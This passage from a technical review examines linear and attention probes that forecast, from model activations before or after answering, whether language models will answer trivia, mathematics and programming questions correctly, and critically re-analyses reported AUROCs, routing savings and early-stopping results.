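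A likely cause is that the questions in a dataset share features that shift all their scores together. Each dataset had its own introduction and set of three examples, and all the city questions had the same form. If these features have any component along the trivia direction, they raise or lower every score by about the same amount, which preserves the ranking but makes the cut-off wrong. Kadavath and colleagues' value head had the same problem with arithmetic. A modest number of graded questions from the new subject would be enough to reset the cut-off, but a system that receives unfamiliar questions without warning would not have them.

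### "I don't know" replies and confident mistakes

Some of the models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer in a set format. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as incorrect. The questions that led to them had scores at the low end, below those of questions that the models tried to answer and got wrong. Both groups had the same label, so training did not force this order. The researchers suggest that the direction may represent confidence, and that a model says "I don't know" only when its confidence is very low.

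Grouping abstentions with mistakes also affects the AUROC. Because it averages over pairs of one correct and one incorrect case, it splits exactly into two parts:

AUROC = w × AUROC(correct against wrong) + (1 − w) × AUROC(correct against "I don't know")

where w is the share of the incorrect group that consists of attempted answers. If w were 0.6 and the two AUROCs were 0.70 and 0.95, the total would be 0.80. A user who can already see that the model has declined to answer needs the 0.70. Ferrando and colleagues' 0.732, which excludes refusals, is closer to this quantity.

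Other experiments suggest that abstention and correctness are only loosely connected. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models first answered questions and later had the option to abstain. In every combination of model and dataset, they abstained more often when their answer had been wrong, but only by 3 to 22 percentage points. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used the same kind of two-stage test with probes. A probe for correctness had an AUROC of at most 0.59. After correction for two measures of confidence, its scores predicted abstention no better than chance, while the activations still predicted it with an AUROC of 0.77. Very little of the information in the activations about whether the model would abstain concerned whether its answer was right.

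Models abstain for different reasons. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates separate difference-of-means directions for ambiguous questions, gaps in knowledge and unsafe requests. If a predictive probe is trained on data where models refuse for several reasons, its output could reflect those reasons as well as the likelihood of a mistake.

The mistakes with high scores are more troublesome because a system relying on the probe would let them through. On birth years, Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and its highest-scoring wrong answers were also for famous people. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues say such errors are often off by one or a few years, but in one of their two examples, the model put A. A. Milne's birth ten years too late. In the other, they give 1962 as Kazimir Malevich's correct birth year.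 Malevich was born in 1879, so either the answer key or the published example is wrong.

These examples fit the idea that the direction responds largely to how familiar the subject is. The model was trained on a lot of text about Milne and still gets the year wrong, just as KEEN can produce a good estimate for Napoleon without showing which facts about him the model lacks.

### Whether timing is what separates this from truth probing

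Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use activations from before the model generates an answer, and they say this is the main way their approach differs from truth probing. Their results, however, suggest a larger difference in what the labels depend on.

On TriviaQA, classifiers given only the question text scored between 0.759 and 0.898, so most of the information they needed to predict the label was in the question. In a truth dataset with one true and one false statement per question, the question alone would give no information about the label. Reading a truth probe's activation earlier would not change this, because it would only remove the words that make the statement true or false.

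The labels also depend heavily on the model. On GSM8K, the weakest of the six models solved 10.7 percent of the problems and the strongest solved 44.3 percent, so at least a third of the problems have different labels for those two models. Truth labels would be the same for both. An answer of "I don't know" counts as incorrect here, even though it makes no claim about the subject.

The two directions may still overlap inside a model. Familiar subjects might both raise the chance of a correct answer and make true statements easier to recognise. Testing for overlap would require training both kinds of probe on the same model and facts, then applying each to the other's task. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their direction with stated confidence and question text, but not with a truth probe.

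## Predicting success on mathematics and programming problems

A model asked for a capital city can often retrieve the answer in a single pass over the question. On a competition mathematics problem, it first writes hundreds or thousands of tokens of working, and each token affects the ones after it. When the model has just finished reading the problem, its activations may not contain the answer, so a predictive probe has to forecast the outcome of work that the model has not begun. The problem's apparent difficulty is useful evidence, but the activations may contain no sign of an error that the model will make 800 tokens later.

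The directions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia questions had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K. Lugoloobi and colleagues instead trained linear probes on mathematics and programming problems themselves, and many of their scores were above 0.8.

### What counts as success

They studied several small Qwen and DeepSeek models and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model whose reasoning can be set to low, medium or high. They sampled several answers to each problem and labelled the problem with the success rate, the result of a majority vote, or pass@5, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of five answers is right. For some models, they also graded the greedy answer.

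To predict success rates, they trained a linear regression probe and used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well it ranked the problems, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. For the yes-or-no labels, they used logistic regression and AUROC. They tried every layer and every marker token between the question and the reply, and kept the layer and token that did best on validation problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best token was usually the marker that closes the user's turn. For GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning, it was always the last marker before the reply.

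On MATH, a set of competition problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored almost the same for greedy answers (0.837) as for majority votes (0.838). The averages over three datasets differ more, at 0.84 and 0.76, mostly because of the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school competition with 30 problems. The model solved two of those problems with greedy decoding and five by majority vote.

### Difficulty for students and difficulty for the model

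One dataset contains about 4,000 problems from the AMC, another American school competition, with difficulty scores estimated from students' results. Lugoloobi and colleagues used it to compare difficulty for humans and for models. They trained one set of probes to predict the human difficulty scores and another to predict each model's success rate on the same problems. The table gives rank correlations. The word-frequency method uses only the words in the problem and gives more weight to rarer words.

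| Method | Students' difficulty, all models | Success rate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Success rate, GPT-OSS low | Success rate, GPT-OSS medium | Success rate, GPT-OSS high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.83–0.87 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Non-linear probe | 0.77–0.87 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Word frequency | 0.72–0.74 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Problem length | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

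Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that models encode how difficult people find a problem more accessibly than whether the model itself will get it wrong. But the students' scores are more precise than GPT-OSS-20B's success rates, because they come from a large number of test-takers, while the success rates come from five samples per problem. If the true rate is 0.5, an estimate from five samples has a standard error of 0.22. At high reasoning, the majority vote was also right on 84 percent of the problems, so many problems probably had success rates at or near 1, which makes them hard to rank. Noise matters less for the Qwen models, which had 50 samples per problem, but their correlation of 0.64 was still well below 0.87. Some of the gap is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

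There is better evidence that difficulty for the model differs from difficulty for students. At every reasoning level, the probe for GPT-OSS-20B's success predicted majority-vote results better than the students' difficulty scores did. The rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the students' scores also fell from about 0.65 at low reasoning to about 0.45 at high. The correlation would fall if longer reasoning let the model solve many problems that students find hard, so that its remaining failures were less related to human difficulty.

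### Why the forecasts get worse with more reasoning

The paper's best-known result is that more reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B more accurate but its success harder to predict. Accuracy rose from 86.6 to 92.0 percent, while the probe's AUROC for majority votes fell from 0.78 to 0.64. But the accuracies are for MATH alone, while the AUROCs are averages over MATH, GSM8K and the 2025 AIME. The results for each benchmark look quite different. The numbers of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the reported accuracies and test-set sizes.

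| Test set | Wrong answers, low and high reasoning | Probe: low, medium, high | Word frequency: low, medium, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 670 and 400 of 5,000 | 0.848, 0.842, 0.855 | 0.771, 0.781, 0.783 |
| AMC | 1,181 and 485 of 2,975 | 0.793, 0.735, 0.691 | 0.692, 0.649, 0.625 |
| GSM8K | 132 and 74 of 1,319 | 0.767, 0.660, 0.680 | 0.670, 0.580, 0.627 |
| AIME 2025 | 18 and 2 of 30 | 0.731, 0.600, 0.375 | 0.602, 0.528, 0.339 |

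The probe did not get worse on MATH, the largest test set. Most of the fall in the average comes from AIME, where the model got only two problems wrong at high reasoning. The average of the other two test sets fell from 0.81 to 0.77. The fall on AMC, which the published average leaves out, is better evidence of a real decline because it is based on hundreds of failures.

Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning changes the model's representations, making the success signal harder for a linear probe to read. But the probe reads an activation from before the reasoning starts, when the settings differ only in the instruction that selects the reasoning level.

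A simpler explanation is that the failures become less predictable. With little reasoning, the model fails on most problems of certain recognisable kinds. With more reasoning, it solves many of these, and the remaining failures may be mostly due to slips, ambiguous problems and errors in the answer key. The word-frequency scores support this explanation. That method doesn't use the model's activations, and its input is the same at every setting, so only the labels can have changed its results. Its scores rose and fell with the probe's on nearly every test set. On AMC, its score fell by 0.07 and the probe's fell by 0.10, so a change in the representations would explain little of the probe's decline.

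Longer reasoning may also make the result more random, since two attempts at the same problem have more steps at which to diverge. In that case, no probe on the question could recover the lost accuracy. Researchers could test this by checking whether sampled answers to the same problem differ more often with longer reasoning.

If the success signal were still present in a non-linear form, a small neural network should be able to find it. At high reasoning, such a probe had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe, which Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret as partial recovery. The whole gain came from AIME, where the non-linear probe scored 0.858 and the linear one 0.375. The non-linear probe did worse on MATH (0.823 against 0.855) and GSM8K (0.610 against 0.680). AIME had 28 right answers and only two wrong ones, so its AUROC is calculated from 56 pairs of one right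 and one wrong answer. The linear probe ordered 21 of these pairs correctly and the non-linear probe 48. The apparent recovery therefore depends on how the probes ranked two problems. The non-linear probe's correlation for success rates on AMC was also only 0.11, so there is no good evidence that it recovers anything.

### Training on mathematics and transferring to it

These results are compatible with the failure of trivia-trained probes on GSM8K because the two experiments test different things. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained and tested their probes on problems from the same dataset, which shows whether the activations contain information about success on those problems. A trivia-trained probe can succeed on GSM8K only if the direction that predicts success on trivia also predicts success on GSM8K.

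Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. Their classifiers were right 65 to 67 percent of the time when trained on GSM8K itself, compared with 50 percent when trained on trivia. If those are balanced accuracies and the scores follow normal distributions, the formulas from the earlier sections convert them to AUROCs of about 0.71 to 0.73. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes scored between 0.63 and 0.77 on the same dataset. The two groups found signals of similar strength once they trained on the task, even though the first group's models had to answer without writing out their working.

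Transfer from one kind of mathematics to another also works better than transfer from trivia, though not always.

| Model | MATH to MATH | GSM8K to MATH | GSM8K to GSM8K | MATH to GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.846 | 0.794 | 0.767 | 0.720 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.739 | 0.589 | 0.640 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 0.845 | 0.662 | 0.761 | 0.710 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.860 | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.692 |

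Probes trained on MATH usually kept most of their accuracy on GSM8K. The exception was the probe for DeepSeek's model, which scored close to chance. For GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, the probe trained on MATH did as well on GSM8K as one trained on GSM8K itself, while transfer from GSM8K to MATH was weaker. MATH covers a wider range of subjects and difficulties, which may help probes transfer, as varied trivia did for factual questions.

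### Programming tasks and the control for length

Programs are easy to grade, because a computer can run them against tests. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The model's first program passed the tests on 40 percent of the tasks. A linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether that program would pass.

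Longer task descriptions tend to come with harder tasks, so the probe could have been detecting length. To test this, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to each of the activation's 2,560 numbers as a function of prompt length, and subtracted it:

adjusted hⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼ × number of prompt tokens)

Here hⱼ is the j-th number in the activation, and aⱼ and bⱼ come from the training tasks. A probe trained on the adjusted activations still scored 0.842. Predicting from length alone scored 0.657, and non-linear models of length did no better.

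Di Cicco repeated the procedure on 50 random splits of the tasks and chose the layer without using the test data. The reported margins of about 0.01 describe only how much the result varied between these splits, which reuse the same tasks. For a new sample of 444 tasks, a standard approximation gives a margin of about 0.035, which is still far smaller than the gap with length.

The more serious problem is that length is a weak baseline. Lugoloobi and colleagues also predicted success on LiveCodeBench, with pass@5 as the label, and included the word-frequency method.

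| Model | Tasks solved | Probe | Word frequency | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

Word frequency came within 0.06 of the probe for the Qwen models and beat it for the DeepSeek model, while length did about as badly as it had for Di Cicco. These results make it likely that 0.657 is far too low an estimate of what the text alone could predict. However, the models and labels differ, so we can't tell how word frequency would have done on Di Cicco's tasks.

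Removing prompt length from the activation still leaves information about the task's topic, vocabulary and format. LiveCodeBench also labels its tasks easy, medium or hard, and Di Cicco did not test how well those labels alone would predict success. The model could write at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, so a correct program that exceeded this limit would have counted as a failure. The probe may therefore have learnt partly which tasks need long solutions, which is hard to predict from prompt length.

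Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes scored only 0.67 to 0.71 for GPT-OSS-20B, which solved 77 to 79 percent of the LiveCodeBench tasks. The probes scored highest for the models that solved the fewest tasks, perhaps because those models succeeded only on a recognisable group of easy problems.

### Sending each problem to a suitable model

A forecast doesn't have to reflect self-knowledge to save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used theirs for routing, which means choosing a model for each problem before any model answers it. For each model i, they trained a probe to estimate the probability p̂ᵢ that its majority vote would be right, and chose the model with the highest value of

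p̂ᵢ − λĉᵢ

where ĉᵢ is the model's average cost, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose λ is 0.2, and a cheap model has cost 0 and an expensive one cost 1. On an easy problem with estimates of 0.90 and 0.95, the values are 0.90 and 0.75, so the cheap model gets the problem. On a hard one with estimates of 0.40 and 0.80, they are 0.40 and 0.60, and the expensive model gets it.

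The pool contained GPT-OSS-20B at its three reasoning levels and two 7-billion-parameter models. These are the results on MATH, with five samples for every problem:

| Choice of model | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, low | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, high | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Router, λ = 1 | 89.0% | $5.34 |
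| Router, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Router, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Perfect knowledge of which models succeed | 95.7% | $6.37 |

The reported saving of up to 70 percent compares the router at λ = 0.1 with always using high reasoning. That comparison is flattering, because always using medium reasoning would have saved 71 percent and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. A fairer comparison is with a random mixture of models. Choosing between low and medium reasoning by coin toss would give 89.0 percent accuracy for $7.89. The router used the probes to reach the same accuracy for $5.34, about a third less.

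On GSM8K, the router gave no benefit. Always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave 94.5 percent accuracy for $0.43, and matching that accuracy with the router cost $0.47. On the 2025 AIME, the router matched the strongest model's 93.3 percent accuracy at 37 percent lower cost, though this test had only 30 problems.

Milios and Pal (2026), in *Scout Before You Route*, used the random mixture as their standard baseline. They tested newer reasoning models and predicted success from the activations of one small model, which read each prompt without generating any text. When they assigned each model a fixed cost, as Lugoloobi and colleagues had, the router failed to beat the mixture on either AIME or MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. This is probably because the length of a reasoning model's output varies greatly between problems. On LiveCodeBench, outputs near the top of a model's length range were 11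 to 121 times longer than those near the bottom.

Milios and Pal therefore trained a second probe on the same activations to predict output length. This cut spending by 9 to 33 percent at equal accuracy on eight of nine datasets, and the router then beat the mixture on six of the nine. On most mathematics and programming datasets, harder problems tended to have longer outputs, so the success forecast alone could predict cost nearly as well. Better forecasts of success would do more to improve accuracy. On seven datasets, the router's most accurate setting was 0.2 to 2.7 points below the best single model.

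*LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) also predicted the success of many models, including closed ones, from the activations of open-weight models. This is plausible for mathematics, where *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found no advantage in using a model's own activations. *LLM Router*'s forecasts had an average AUROC of 0.88 across a pool of models that ranged from GPT-OSS-20B to Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.81 for the best method based on text embeddings. But when both routers ignored cost and chose the model with the highest forecast, their accuracies were 83.4 and 83.0 percent, respectively. Ranking questions better for each model helps a router only when it changes which model has the highest forecast.

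### Forecasts partway through the reasoning

Once a model has started working on a problem, a probe can use more information, but there is still no final answer to check. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained small non-linear probes at ten-percent intervals through two models' working on three mathematics datasets. Half of the final answers were correct in each case. Before the models generated their first token, the probes were 60 to 76 percent accurate, 2 to 7 percentage points better than a classifier that used only the text.

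Using more of a model's working did not always improve predictions of whether it would answer correctly. On olympiad problems, prediction accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B was 76.4 percent at the start of the output and 75.9 percent at the end. For Mistral-7B on algebra problems, it rose from 64.7 to 80.2 percent, but most of the gain came in the last tenth of the output, where the answer appears.

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) reports that a probe predicted whether the model would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. Half of the problems came from the two easiest levels of MATH and half from the two hardest, and Qwen3-8B solved 85 percent of the easy half and 32 percent of the hard half. Knowing only which half a problem came from would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.77. David also stopped the model after 512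 tokens, a limit that 566 of the 1,500 solutions reached, so many failures may be solutions that were cut off before they reached an answer. The paper has no probe at the end of the question to compare with, so it is unclear whether the four tokens improved the prediction.

Reasoning models often reach an answer, doubt it and try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split this reasoning into chunks at words like "wait" and "alternatively", with one intermediate answer in each, and had another language model grade the answers. They then trained a probe to predict whether each answer was correct from the activation at the end of its chunk. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, AUROCs were 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.83 on GSM8K.

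These are answer probes, but Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on MATH to predict, from earlier points in the chunk, whether the next intermediate answer would be correct. Its accuracy was 65 percent a tenth of the way through, 69 percent halfway, 74 percent just before the end and 79 percent at its peak. Most of the improvement therefore came at the beginning of the chunk and again near the answer. These figures are hard to judge on their own because about 77 percent of the model's intermediate answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have been nearly as accurate as the probe at its peak. Training also gave extra weight to the rarer wrong answers, which can lower accuracy even when a probe separates right answers from wrong ones well.

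A practical test avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues stopped the model as soon as the probe's estimate for an intermediate answer passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6 percent and the model wrote 19 percent fewer tokens. With a threshold of 0.85, accuracy was 88.2 percent and the model wrote 24 percent fewer tokens. Stopping every problem after a fixed number of intermediate answers lowered accuracy by up to 5 points compared with using the probe, for the same number of tokens.

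Zhang and colleagues infer that the model has information about correctness that it fails to use, since it keeps working after a probe could have stopped it. But the reduction in computation alone doesn't show that the probe detects whether individual answers are correct. A probe that detected only whether a problem was easy would also outperform a fixed limit, because it would stop the model early on easy problems and let it continue on hard ones.

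## Comparing the signal before and after the answer

Later tokens can attend to the question, so an answer probe can use most of the information available to a predictive probe, plus the answer itself. It should usually do at least as well on the same items. How much better it does depends on how the model decodes, how long its answers are, and whether the prompt already contains the information needed.

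### One score for every sampled answer

A predictive probe gives every sampled answer to a question the same score, so it can't rank the right answers to that question above the wrong ones. This limits its AUROC even if its score for every question exactly matches the model's success rate.

Suppose a dataset has three equally frequent questions with success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the probe's score for each question is its success rate. Half of all sampled answers are then correct, divided among the questions like this:

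| Success rate (probe's score) | Share of correct answers | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9/15 | 1/15 |
| 0.5 | 5/15 | 5/15 |
| 0.1 | 1/15 | 9/15 |

For a randomly drawn correct answer and a randomly drawn wrong one, the correct answer has the higher score with probability (9 × 14 + 5 × 9) / 225 = 0.76. The two scores tie with probability (9 × 1 + 5 × 5 + 1 × 9) / 225, or about 0.191. Ties count half, so

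AUROC = 0.76 + 0.191 / 2 ≈ 0.856

No score based on the question alone can do better. About two-thirds of the shortfall comes from ties, and the rest comes from lucky answers to hard questions and unlucky answers to easy ones. The limit depends on how the success rates are distributed across questions. It would be about 0.833 if they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 0.5 if every question had the same rate.

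Under greedy decoding, each question has one fixed answer, so the limit is 1, although a linear probe may fall well short of it.

An answer probe has no such limit in either case, because different answers produce different activations. But a high AUROC doesn't show that it is using this advantage. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives a formula that separates comparisons between answers to the same question from comparisons between answers to different questions:

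pooled AUROC = (N_same × A_same + N_diff × A_diff) / (N_same + N_diff)

Here N is the number of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and A is the share of those pairs that the score ranks correctly. In the paper's experiments on model certainty during reasoning, 99.05 percent of the pairs came from different questions. One certainty measure, the logit gap, ranked 80.1 percent of those pairs correctly but only 58.3 percent of the pairs from the same question. Its pooled AUROC was 0.799, which barely reflects the weaker same-question result because so few pairs were of that kind. An answer probe could likewise get a high pooled AUROC by only carrying forward a prediction made from the question.

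Sampled answers begin to differ as soon as the model starts writing. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a looped model, which passes each token through the same layers several times, after it had written 48 tokens of reasoning. Among 412 responses that had not yet stated an answer, a probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. A classifier using word frequencies in the prompt and the same 48 tokens scored 0.641. Only 45 of the answers were wrong, so the size of the probe's lead is uncertain, and the probe did not beat every text classifier the author tried.

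### Questions answered from memory

The clearest comparisons use questions with no accompanying passage, so the model has to recall the answer or work it out. For example, Orgad and colleagues' probes on trivia questions predicted correctness better at the exact answer than at the end of the question.

*HARISSA* uses probes to decide which size of model should handle a query. On medical exam questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.63 before the answer and 0.83 after it. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it was 0.81 before and 0.92 after. However, the researchers had fine-tuned the model to predict correctness from its activation after the answer. This raised the later probe's AUROC by 0.12 on the medical questions and 0.09 on BBH, but the earlier probe's by at most 0.04. If the published scores come from the fine-tuned model, the gaps before fine-tuning were only about 0.08 to 0.12 on the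 medical questions and 0.02 to 0.06 on BBH.

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, adapted the model's input instead, inserting a few trainable vectors, usually at the beginning, and training them together with a linear probe. The model's weights stayed fixed, but the inserted vectors changed the activations at every later position. The probe therefore reads the activations the model produces when given something like a learned instruction, rather than those that produced the answer.

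They tested three Qwen3 models on TriviaQA, GSM8K and MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. The table gives AUROCs measured after the answer, first for an ordinary linear probe and then for the adapted one.

| Dataset | 0.6B model | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766, 0.793 | 0.762, 0.856 | 0.755, 0.868 |
| GSM8K | 0.821, 0.879 | 0.776, 0.839 | 0.704, 0.783 |
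| MedQA | 0.514, 0.519 | 0.700, 0.734 | 0.737, 0.838 |

The adapted probe, when moved to the end of the question, still beat the ordinary probe after the answer in eight of the nine combinations. This shows that an ordinary linear probe can miss so much information that switching to a better probe helps more than reading the signal after the answer. It doesn't show that the question is as informative as the answer, because the two probes differ in type as well as position.

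Mrykhin and Malykh also used one model's activations to judge another model's trivia answers. The best detector was usually the largest model, Qwen3-32B, even when a different model had written the answers. Once an answer is written, another capable model can apparently judge it about as well as the model that wrote it, or better. But the adapted probes did not transfer well to new tasks. After training on two of the datasets with Gemma 3 12B, they scored only 0.52 to 0.63 on the third.

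### Answers drawn from a supplied passage

Two other studies put a passage before the question in the prompt and told the model to answer from it. They mainly test whether the answer is faithful to the passage, not whether the model can recall a fact. Because the passage comes first, the activations over the question can already reflect whether the model has found the answer.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, used a probe that reads many tokens at once. It learns a vector q that determines how much weight each token's activation receives:

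αⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ)

estimated risk = σ(w · Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ + b)

The probe was trained on the share of ten sampled answers that were wrong (1 minus the estimated success rate). Probes applied before the answer usually did better when trained on these shares than on yes-or-no labels.

Each cell in the table gives the AUROC before the answer and then after it, for questions from SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The model can usually copy the answer to a SQuAD question from the passage, while HotpotQA questions require it to combine several facts.

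| Model | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.692, 0.801 | 0.663, 0.680 | 0.625, 0.681 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.802, 0.833 | 0.712, 0.744 | 0.588, 0.727 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.857, 0.875 | 0.815, 0.773 | 0.748, 0.748 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.770, 0.821 | 0.741, 0.744 | 0.655, 0.728 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.780, 0.785 | 0.716, 0.725 | 0.633, 0.693 |

The later probe led by an average of about 0.04 on SQuAD, less than 0.01 on Natural Questions and 0.07 on HotpotQA. Miftakhova and Zaytsev conclude that reasoning and longer answers make the outcome depend more on what happens during generation. The HotpotQA figures may be unreliable, because half of them are identical to two decimal places whether the probe was trained on shares or on yes-or-no labels, and two different sets of labels would rarely give the same scores.

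For Qwen3.5-9B on Natural Questions, the earlier probe scored 0.04 higher than the later one. The later probe used only the tokens of the answer, while the earlier one could use any token in the passage and question, so the gap doesn't show that the model lost information as it answered. A probe that used both sets of tokens would have been a fairer test of what the answer adds.

The type of probe often mattered more than its position. For Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD, a linear probe on the unweighted average of the prompt's activations scored 0.586 before the answer, while the best attention probe scored 0.802. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the linear probes scored 0.69 to 0.82 before the answer and 0.91 to 0.95 after it. Attention probes nearly closed this gap for three of the four models.

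Very short answers may explain why. When the reply is a single token rather than a page of working, the model computes it directly from the activation at the end of the prompt, so a probe there can in effect read the answer before the model outputs it. Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes that activation, while an attention probe can give it most of the weight. On MMLU-Pro, where the answer is a letter, Qwen2.5-7B's attention probe scored 0.744 before the answer and 0.754 after it.

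*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) compares single activations at the last prompt token and the last answer token for three models in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two. Singh made the Hinglish text by replacing some content words in the Hindi text with English ones. The models answered under greedy decoding. Each cell again gives the AUROC before and after the answer.

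| Model | English | Hindi | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769, 0.811 | 0.956, 0.973 | 0.932, 0.949 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.755, 0.894 | 0.947, 0.990 | 0.893, 0.977 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.771, 0.837 | 0.968, 0.983 | 0.962, 0.981 |

Probes did better at the later position in all nine cases, by 0.04 to 0.14 in English. The results for the other two languages are harder to trust. Only 17 of Mistral's 2,242 Hindi answers counted as faithful, compared with 61 percent of its English ones. Singh graded answers by how many words they shared with a single reference answer. This method would reject a correct English answer to a Hindi question. If that happened often, a probe could score well by predicting which language the model would use.

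Probes trained on English also did better on Hinglish than on English. Qwen's later probe scored 0.837 on English and 0.934 on Hinglish. Singh takes this as evidence that the truth signal persists when languages are mixed, but it may also mean that the Hinglish labels were easier to predict.

A probe can show a real gain in accuracy after the answer is written without checking the answer against anything. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models wrote conclusions from sets of premises. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features of the answers, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the model's activations. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so a reader could spot many of the wrong answers without knowing what followed from the premises.

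### The model's verdict on its own answer

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) read activations at four positions: the third token of the question, the last token of the answer, the newline after the answer, and the last token of a prompt asking whether the answer was correct. The first position was a control, because the model had processed only three tokens of the question by then. They did not read activations at the end of the question.

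Their main experiment used Gemma 3 27B and 7,227 trivia questions without passages. The model answered each question under greedy decoding, replied Y or N when shown its answer and asked whether that answer was correct, and then gave a second answer. The probes predicted the Y or N, whether the model would change its answer, and whether the second answer would be correct. No probe was used to predict whether the first answer was correct, so the scores are not comparable with those of the answer probes above.

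At the newline, a probe predicted the Y or N with an AUROC of 0.986. A combination of the model's stated confidence, the probability of its answer and whether that answer was correct scored 0.908. Among wrong answers, the probe scored 0.958 and the combination, without correctness, scored 0.715. Activations at the third question token added nothing. The newline comes before the request for a verdict, so the activation there contains an assessment of the answer that the model made unprompted.

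Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether this assessment was only a forecast carried over from the question. They estimated each question's success rate from 20 sampled answers and included it among the other predictors. Adding the newline probe to these predictors still raised the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.958 for predicting whether the model would change its answer. They also report a cosine of 0.007 between the verdict and success-rate directions. The AUROC gain is better evidence, because Ying and colleagues found that a low cosine can be misleading.

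An experiment with wrong answers written by GPT-4o gives more direct evidence that the model assesses the answer itself. For the same 1,929 questions, Gemma accepted 31 percent of plausible wrong answers, 11 percent of clearly wrong answers on the same topic, and 2 percent of answers on an unrelated subject. A score that depended only on the question would have been the same for all three kinds of answer.

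To test whether the newline activation affects the verdict, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages and then restored one original activation at a time. They measured how well the model's verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal distribution, and a d′ of 0 means no separation. Removing the answer reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the newline's activation at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, so this activation is enough to recover most of the model's judgement. Disrupting the newline alone had no effect, apparently because the last answer token contains much of the same information. Restoring the activation one token after the newline also had no effect. A probe could detect the judgement there, but the model does not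 appear to use it.

The probe was less successful at predicting which mistakes the model could fix. Among 856 wrong answers that the model changed, the probe predicted whether the new answer was right with an AUROC of 0.614, while the behavioural measures did no better than chance. When GPT-4o supplied the wrong answers, the probe scored 0.81 to 0.86, but the model often only had to give the answer it had originally known, so a forecast from the question might account for much of that score.

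### Two proposed pathways

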